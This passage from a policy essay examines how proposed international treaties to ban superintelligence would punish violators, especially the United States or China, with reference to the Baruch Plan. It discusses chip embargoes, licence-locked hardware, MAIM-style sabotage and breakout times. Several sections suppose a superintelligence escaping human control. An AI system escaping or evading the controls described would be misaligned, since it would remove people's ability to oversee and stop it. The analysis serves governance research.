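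Like Gromyko's draft of June 1946, the treaty leaves punishment to national governments and the Security Council. But it would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, even if no permanent member had ratified it, so no great power could stop other countries from putting it into effect. A ban between two small countries would achieve little if neither could afford the training it prohibited.

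Miotti and Wasil left enforcement mainly to an international agency that the parties would negotiate later. Those negotiations could go unfinished for a long time. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, and they still have nuclear weapons. The text is stronger on what governments must do at home. Under Article IV, each government would rehearse stopping a training run and show that it could do so quickly, which would help a government that wanted to end a violation by one of its companies. Wasil invited others to strengthen the treaty, and Miotti went on to co-write a much broader plan.

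### Punishment by the violator's own government

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the British campaign group ControlAI, begins with national law. In its first phase, countries would immediately create regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences permanently and have individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

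No foreign power could veto these penalties, because each country would impose them on its own companies. But they would fail if the government itself had ordered the project. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators with enough independence from politicians, but in China the Communist Party directs the regulators. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticized the country's financial rules. They could presumably stop an AI company just as abruptly with the leadership's support, but not if the leadership wanted the company's model.

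Local officials could also protect a company against Beijing's wishes. During the anti-smog campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI laboratory that brings a province growth and prestige might receive similar protection. China would then break the treaty without its leaders having chosen to, and foreign governments would find it hard to distinguish this from a violation the leaders had chosen.

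In the second phase of *A Narrow Path*, international institutions would keep rivalry between states from undermining the controls. A cheating government is mainly a problem for this later phase. The plan has the practical advantage that countries could begin without a treaty, but they would have to restrain their own companies before anyone had settled what to do about a rival that didn't. Miotti, Bilge and colleagues want states to coordinate their response, and they warn of the dangers of one side imposing it unilaterally. MIRI's provision allowing a single state to attack would fit badly with that aim.

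The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in 2024 and developed it in a 2025 paper, according to the organization's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine the models above it. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that its developer paused work. The rule would ideally cover military models too, and an international laboratory would get no exemption.

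The outcome would depend heavily on which institute judged which model. Tests for the worst dangers require access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may get such access only to models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. An American institute would judge American models, and the United States would have no formal veto over the finding. But the government would employ the evaluators, so an administration determined to continue could pressure them to find the risk acceptable.

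The treaty can also be read much more strictly, because the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If all of them must be convinced, one sceptical foreign institute could stop a training run, and a deadlock would count against the developer. If only the home institute must be convinced, the developer's own government can clear the model. Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for institutes that disagree. It was also unclear who would judge for China, which had no official national institute when they wrote, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

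PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands, would rely on an international AI safety agency instead. In the 2024 version that Scholefield and colleagues summarize, the rules apply to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with further criteria for size and expected capabilities. Test results help decide whether work may continue. An international agency is less likely than a national institute to favour the developer's government. But its refusal would not by itself stop the work, and if the United States or China went ahead anyway, other states would still need a way to penalize it.

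### Exclusion from trade, laboratories and chips

Trade restrictions would penalize states without using force. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whether states meet agreed standards. Scholefield and colleagues explain that, to earn a certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that tolerated forbidden training would presumably lose its certificate, and certified states would then restrict AI trade with it at their own borders.

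This is closer to Baruch's certain penalty than most AI proposals are. Governments would accept the penalty when they joined, and the Security Council would not have to order it. A great power might still be able to protect itself, depending on who issued the certificates. Trager's group mentions two possible models, the International Organization for Standardization and the body that manages internet domain names, and neither gives the Security Council's permanent members a veto. Certificates that expired every year would also help, because a deadlock over renewal would leave the suspect uncertified, much like a failed vote under the Iran snapback.

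Some evidence suggests that penalties of this kind work. Steven Hoffman and others found in 2022 that treaties had been more effective when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms, and Trager's group drew on that result. But governments may be more willing to sign and obey trade treaties because they profit from them, so the finding does not show that trade penalties would make an arms treaty work. Scholefield and colleagues think exclusion could be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both adopted it. The two would then be excluding everyone else. If certified countries instead had to exclude one of the two, they would give up the products of some of the world's largest AI companies, and each would be tempted to keep buying.

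Other proposals offer benefits that a treaty could withdraw. Under Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil proposed a similar laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in a separate 2023 paper. Members could punish a violator by denying it access to the laboratory's results. That would be a real loss for a country with no AI industry of its own, but the United States or China could continue with its own engineers and chips.

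A joint laboratory would also bring back the danger of seizure, which the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had tried to reduce by balancing nuclear plants among countries. A government that seized the AI laboratory on its soil could copy the most advanced model in hours, and other governments could never be sure of recovering every copy. Those governments could keep their own copies to preserve the balance, but these could also be stolen.

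Withholding chips would hurt a large AI power more than shutting it out of a laboratory. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would deny AI chips and the means of making them to states outside the treaty. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since October 2022, so an embargo on China would extend an existing policy. An embargo on the United States would be far harder to organize. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could do most of the damage by withholding ASML's machines and TSMC's chips, but Taiwan depends on American arms and the Netherlands depends on NATO.

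An embargo also does nothing about chips a country already has. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours. Elon Musk's xAI assembled roughly that many at one site in 2024. Cutting off new chips might hold back a violator's next generation of models but could not stop a training run that was about to begin.

### Chips that stop by themselves

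*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to stop a large training run itself. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine export controls, production limits and a chip registry with changes to the hardware. Chips could contain a tamper-proof limit on computation, or need a new licence to keep working. Other chips could connect only in fixed groups too small for a large training run.

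Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the scheme to income tax. Employers withhold tax before paying wages, and the tax office later collects from anyone who underpaid. Similarly, licences and built-in limits would block most violations beforehand, while regulators would seize illicit chips or fine data centres afterwards. If licences expired automatically, imposing a sanction would not require a vote that someone could veto. Scher and colleagues list a similar option for states that leave their treaty.

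Whoever issued the licences would have great power over the chips' owners. If Washington and Beijing both had to approve each licence, either could halt the other's data centres by not approving their licences. If each government licensed its own chips, the lock would restrain companies but not the government itself. An international body could issue the licences instead, but its voting rule would then matter as much as the Security Council's does now.

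The comparison with tax also fails when the violator is a great power. A tax office can seize property because the state backs it. A foreign regulator would need military force to seize chips from an American or Chinese government laboratory, and it could collect a fine only if the violator was willing to pay. Enforcement would therefore depend almost entirely on prevention, much of which relies on hardware that Al Ramiah and colleagues admit is not ready for use. Manufacturers would also have to modify or replace chips already in service, and a country that made its own chips could leave out the lock.

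Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the compute threshold quickly, on the advice of an expert panel, as algorithms improve. This is sensible, but a government could agree to automatic limits at one threshold and later find its chips locked at a much lower one. Baruch's changeable list of dangerous activities carried the same risk.

The table shows where the power to protect a violator would lie in five of the designs.

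| Proposal | Who decides | Who acts | If the United States or China breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Each government, or the Security Council | National authorities | It can veto Council sanctions |
| *A Narrow Path*, first phase | National regulators | The same regulators | It can overrule or replace its regulator |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes | Member states | Its own institute may clear the model, and it must carry out any pause itself |
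| Trager's certification | The certifying body | Certified states, at their borders | It loses trade if the others hold together |
| Compute Pause Button | Whoever licenses the chips | The chips, then regulators | Its licensed chips stop, unless it can license, unlock or replace them |

These proposals have similar gaps partly because the same people worked on several of them. Miotti co-wrote the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*. Bilge wrote his own treaty, co-wrote *A Narrow Path* and advised Scholefield and colleagues. Meindertsma founded PauseAI and is one of Al Ramiah's co-authors. If these texts contain little about a great power's veto, that is only weak evidence that many independent experts considered it and thought it unimportant.

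### A council, or a switch for every state

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, outlines a system with room for majority sanctions. A framework convention states general duties first and leaves much of the detail to protocols. In this proposal, a protocol could set up a council for the main political decisions, an agency to monitor states and a mechanism to settle disputes. How the United States or China would be treated would depend on how the council voted and whether an accused state could refuse to have its case heard. If the adjudicator were separate from the council, it could at least find a violation while the council was deadlocked over the penalty.

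At the other extreme, a scheme called Multi-Sovereign MAIM would give every participating nation the means to act. MAIM stands for "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. An international organization controlling computing resources would share this power with its member states, and middle powers such as France and Britain could help set it up. No permanent member could protect its own project by voting, because any other member could halt it alone.

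Spreading the power so widely would make mistakes more likely. If twenty states each had a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly halting a lawful project, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be about 18 per cent a year. That may be tolerable if a halt means a few lost days of computing. A wrongful halt would be much worse if a state had to bomb the data centre, or if the owner mistook sabotage for the start of a war.

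### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur, convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. By about the start of 2026 it had ten member organizations, including PauseAI, more than forty advisers, and a budget of $7,500 a month. Guerreschi also lists prominent people who have recommended the 1946 plan as a model without joining his group. One of them, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, called it "an important avenue to explore" in 2024. Someone can favour international control without accepting Baruch's terms on punishment.

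Guerreschi gives only a brief account of what went wrong in 1946. He writes that the Coalition will learn from the plan's mistakes and apply "a more effective treaty-making model". *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, his earlier funding request, says the model should also be more inclusive. Neither appeal mentions the veto, Baruch's penalties or the Soviet objections. Guerreschi implies that governments failed because they negotiated in the wrong way.

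The history gives this diagnosis little support. No government could veto the UN Atomic Energy Commission's report, yet the talks still failed. A more inclusive conference would have faced the same disputes over disarmament, ownership and inspection. Better procedure might have made Baruch less insistent on forcing a vote, but it would not have given Stalin a reason to abandon his bomb program.

The Coalition's original method could have reduced the great powers' control over the negotiations. In the funding request, Guerreschi wanted a critical mass of smaller states to design and launch the process, while the organizers also tried to persuade the United States and China to take part. If those smaller states could adopt a text by majority, neither power could block its adoption.

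The World Federalist Movement, one of the Coalition's founding partners, coordinated the campaign for the International Criminal Court. Governments adopted the court's statute in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to seven, over American and Chinese opposition. The statute also limits the veto's role in enforcement. The Security Council can suspend a case for a year only by passing a resolution, so any permanent member can veto the suspension and let the case continue.

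The United States, China and Russia have never ratified the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. In March 2023 the Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member of the Court, had a duty to arrest him when he visited in September 2024 but did not. The smaller states had created a court that no great power could veto, but they could not make a member arrest a great power's president. An AI treaty made in the same way could allow a finding that the United States or China had violated it, but its members would have the same trouble enforcing that finding.

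By the later appeal, Guerreschi had largely given up on starting with the smaller states. He writes that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter without the United States and China, and that everything is "in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Coalition now concentrates on about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to co-lead a treaty, among them JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. It also uses the coincidence that Trump was born on 14 June 1946, the day Baruch spoke. This approach may be more realistic, but it gives each president a veto over the negotiations, because either can end them by losing interest.

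Neither appeal removes the veto from enforcement. The earlier one proposes an AI Safety Agency to "set and enforce" global standards, a public laboratory with several hundred billion dollars in funding, and an agency for secure computer systems. Guerreschi does not specify there how the Safety Agency would vote, what penalties it could impose or who would enforce them against a great power. Exclusion from such a large laboratory would be a serious penalty for most countries. But the United States and China would probably have to provide much of its money, so the other members could hardly expel either without putting the laboratory at risk.

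Guerreschi would welcome a treaty only if it both prevented superintelligence and reduced the global concentration of power and wealth. He understands why some people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that became an authoritarian world government. The second condition makes the veto harder to discard, because an agency strong enough to punish the United States could punish almost anyone, and a veto is one crude way to restrain it. Guerreschi expects the way governments make the treaty to help prevent authoritarian rule. A fair negotiation can produce fair rules, but the agency would also need courts, limited terms of office or a high voting threshold to make its later leaders follow them.

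## Whether the United States and China would accept punishment they could not block

A critic could say that the AI drafts repeat Baruch's mistake. The argument runs:

1. Great powers refuse treaties under which others can punish them against their will.
2. The AI drafts contain a clause that would allow this.
3. The United States and China will therefore refuse the drafts.

The 1946 talks are weak evidence for the first premise, because the Soviet Union would probably have refused the plan even without the punishment clause. The United States and China have since joined treaties that let others rule against them, and both have found ways to avoid the consequences.

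### How the two powers treat rulings against them

In August 1946, two months after Baruch's speech, the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", so it could decide for itself which cases the Court might hear. When the Court ruled in 1986 that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

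Congress in effect gave the United States a veto that the Chemical Weapons Convention had left out. Under the Convention, a state cannot veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, which makes it look like a better precedent. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Convention allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

In 1996 China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which includes compulsory arbitration. The Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea in 2013. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute concerned sovereignty and boundaries and was therefore outside the tribunal's power to decide. When the tribunal ruled against it in 2016, China declared the award null and void.

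The first premise is therefore too strong. Great powers sign treaties that allow rulings against them, especially if the penalty is mild or they can escape it. The United States has even suffered penalties under WTO trade rules. But neither power has agreed to let other states order severe punishment for a programme that it considers vital to its security. If the two governments wanted an AI ban, they might sign it and then restore their veto through a reservation, a national law or defiance. Other countries would much prefer the reservation, because they would know about it before giving up their own chips.

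The premise that the United States and China could not block punishment is only partly true. Under MIRI's September 2025 draft, the council could outvote either power but could only recommend sanctions. Under the November draft, either power could probably block a ruling. Neither could stop another party from attacking its AI project, but a rival could attack without a treaty too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

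The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI accidents, but not to let each other inspect or punish anything. Their first official talks on AI were in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on AI chips. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

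When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the White House in September, they agreed on its American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to the Chinese account, Xi also spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House set no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

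Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold. Such a channel could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would not help against a government hiding a forbidden training run, because that government would be responsible for sending the alert. By 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

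In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent later disclosed their understanding on military AI. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article from Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

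On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He said the problem with superintelligence is that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a notable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China.

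Two other events in September 2026 created no duties for governments. On the 23rd, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, in a week when world leaders at the UN were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Replying for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement* that such calls were welcome but the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. On the 29th, Trump and six American technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and cannot be legally enforced, even against the companies.

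China has shown more interest in international institutions, but on terms that protect sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called on states to respect each other's sovereignty when supplying AI and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also supported talks within the UN framework on creating an international body to govern AI. Such a body would suit China if the Security Council handled enforcement, because China, as a permanent member, could veto any punishment. The initiative doesn't mention a body that could punish China.

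Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about starting small. In their 2025 paper, they propose beginning with confidence-building and transparency and working up to the full ban. The dialogue would fit that first stage.

None of this is much evidence about the veto, because a government that rejects the ban itself has no need to consider who would enforce it. Trump has promised not to permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", VOA reports. The two governments could refuse the AI drafts solely because they oppose a ban, and the critic's conclusion would then be true even though the argument for it was wrong.

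### Two rivals and no safe majority

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and could expect to win most votes. The United States and China are much closer in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither country could be sure of controlling a council, so both could be punished under a rule without a veto, and China would have less reason than the Soviet Union had to call the rule unfair.

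But two rivals who cannot predict the votes may both prefer to avoid even a fair risk of punishment. They can easily agree on a veto, since each gets protection in return for granting it to the other. The great powers made this bargain in 1945, when they wrote the veto into the UN Charter. MIRI's November draft would let the United States and China make it again. Shared leadership may therefore make an agreement more likely, but also more likely to include a veto.

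A close race also increases the reward for cheating. One secret training run might put a country six months behind in the lead, but would do little for one ten years behind. McGuire argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. The United States would have to give up a lead that Bessent considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

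Sanctions would also hurt the two powers unequally, even if the votes were balanced. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes Chinese chip makers as "probably many years behind". The best Nvidia chip China can buy is the second-tier H200, and it needs licences even for that. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

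China is thus already under much of the embargo that a treaty might threaten, though nobody has ruled that it broke any rule. The United States could therefore offer to sell it more chips. China might accept the treaty in return, and would lose the chips again if it cheated. If each delivery depended on a recent inspection, cutting off the supply would not need a new vote. The offer will lose value as China makes more of its own chips. Trump has already said of the Chinese that if the Americans don't sell them chips, "they'll make them themselves".

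### A government that fears its own ASI

Fear alone did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up its veto in 1946, even though Baruch told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". But an atomic bomb mainly endangers the people it is dropped on, so a government may want one for itself while fearing everyone else's. If MIRI is right, ASI would also kill the people of the country that built it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, similarly contrasts nuclear weapons, which are tools that humans use, with superintelligent systems, which would be agents that pursue their own objectives. A government that believed ASI would kill its own people would not want to cheat, so it would not need a veto to protect itself from punishment.

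The United States or China might still want a veto in case of a false accusation. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes the claim that all countries' interests are "aligned" when it comes to preventing AI from taking over. Even if that is true, countries can still disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistaken embargo.

A government that feared a rival's ASI would probably accept some risk of wrongful punishment in order to restrain that rival. Suppose it considers a rival's ASI a hundred times worse than a wrongful embargo on itself. If enforcement without a veto cut the chance of a rival ASI from 10 to 8 per cent, the expected benefit would equal avoiding two wrongful embargoes. A 20 per cent chance of being wrongly embargoed would be an expected harm of only a fifth of an embargo. On these numbers the government should accept the risk, even if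 the chance of wrongful punishment were several times higher. But if the rival would build ASI despite enforcement, the government would take on this risk for no benefit.

The two presidents also don't seem to be this frightened. Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Xi wants AI to remain under human control at all times, which assumes that humans can control it. Bessent talks about Chinese models mainly as weapons a rival might use. Persuasion reports that the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Officials who did that are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

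Even sincere fear might not last as long as the treaty. MIRI wants a halt that could continue for decades, and the successors of a president who signed it in alarm might see it only as an expensive restriction. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded from the 1940s that radical plans for international control can win wide support, but that the support may be weak or cynical. A treaty without a veto is most useful after one government has stopped being afraid, but the best time to get that government's signature is before then, which is a reason to settle the voting rule at the start.

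### A clause that nobody can carry out

The United States and China might risk very little by signing if no one could carry out the punishment. A council could vote to close an American data centre, but no country is likely to bomb the United States to enforce the vote. Acheson's objection in 1946, that there was no international sheriff, applies to any state with a large nuclear arsenal. On this view, Washington and Beijing could give up their vetoes as a gesture and still be protected by their weapons.

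A clause that was only a gesture would not reassure the other side. If China can ignore the clause, the United States gains nothing from China's signature and has no more reason than before to stop its own programme. It is hard to see how a clause that was effective against a nuclear power could also be easy for one to sign.

China and the United States would both have reasons to distrust a treaty that exposed them to punishment they could not block. In March 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate, and that October they vetoed a much milder resolution on Syria. China has seen how an authorization of force for one purpose can be used for another, and it would read an AI treaty with this in mind.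 American senators would be just as suspicious. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it.

Other states could impose lesser penalties, such as a chip embargo or a loss of trade, without starting a war. These penalties would harm a great power, so a promise to accept them means more than a promise to accept an attack, but it is also harder to obtain.

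### Breakout time

The 1946 consultants had hoped to rely on early warning and a balance of atomic plants instead of punishment. For AI, the amount of warning depends on breakout time, the time between a country's open decision to break the treaty and its obtaining the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues concede that this could be short while AI chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild.

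If a country had a million H100 chips lawfully running existing models in monitored data centres and then expelled the inspectors, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit, in 29 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce ASI, and preparing one takes longer than running it. Even so, other governments would have perhaps a few months to react, compared with the twelve that Baruch feared would be too few.

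Everyone would know that the inspectors had left, so the warning would be clear. MIRI's monitoring is meant to expose secret violations. For open ones, Scher and colleagues rely on diplomacy and sanctions, and on sabotage or force if these fail. An embargo on new chips would be too slow, which leaves the options most likely to start a war.

The veto would matter much less if governments had a decade of warning. If Russia blocked sanctions in the first year, other governments could organize their own embargo, bargain with the violator or wait for a change of leadership. They could also rebuild their capacity to inspect and sabotage. Dismantling the chips would therefore provide some of the protection that Baruch sought from certain punishment, without requiring a council to vote during the crisis.

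Scher and colleagues left the chips in place so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and because they thought strong verification and political will would be enough to stop a violator. The choice is understandable, since few governments would scrap an industry their companies depend on. Trump said in November that he would keep promoting data centres at home. But the more permissive treaty relies more heavily on quick punishment, the kind of enforcement a great power can best resist.

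Better algorithms would shorten the warning under either version. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for ten years, the same result would take about 59,000 times less computation. A run that now needs a million H100s for 29 days would then need sixteen for about a month, and both MIRI drafts let anyone keep sixteen without monitoring. The decade of warning therefore lasts only if the drafts' restrictions on research hold.

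### Why a second superintelligence would not restore the balance

In the 1946 scheme, a country whose neighbour seized an atomic plant could seize the plants on its own territory and build bombs too. The result would be dangerous, but each government would control its weapons and could threaten to retaliate, and deterrence needs both conditions. If the danger of ASI is that nobody can control it, a country could not use a second ASI to threaten retaliation, and there would be no government in control of the first that could decide to back down.

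A rival project would also add another chance of disaster. If each project had a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would escape would be 36 per cent. The risks might well be linked, because both sides would use similar methods, but the second project could not make the first safer.

A government that thinks ASI can be controlled will instead fear a rival who owns one, and building its own may seem the obvious reply. But the balance between two such countries would be fragile, because the first to finish might disarm the other before it caught up. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a Japanese summary of a plan published in July 2026, rivals would therefore have a strong motive to attack the leader with sabotage or conventional war before it could deploy its system.

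*AI 2040* is a plan from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters and policy researchers. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Each side could destroy the other's computing power, so a country that cheated would expect to lose the machines it needed. This would restore a balance by removing capacity instead of adding it. The plan also spreads computing power and robot production to other countries, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants. Trump, by contrast, has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

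The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar exposure in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each to two missile defence sites and left both open to a nuclear attack they could not block. They accepted this because each kept its own means of retaliation and no council of other states had any say. The precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing might tolerate a threat from each other more readily than punishment imposed by a majority of other states.

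That threat would be less certain with computers than with missiles. Each side would have to find nearly all of the other's chips and keep the ability to destroy them, while the other side could hide them or move them underground. The attack would also have to stop short of nuclear war. Agreed shutdown switches would be safer than bombs, but each government would have to trust that its rival could not trigger them by mistake or use them in an unrelated quarrel. The missile treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States wanted better defences and withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. An AI agreement that ended the same way would give other governments six months to respond, unless the chips were already gone.
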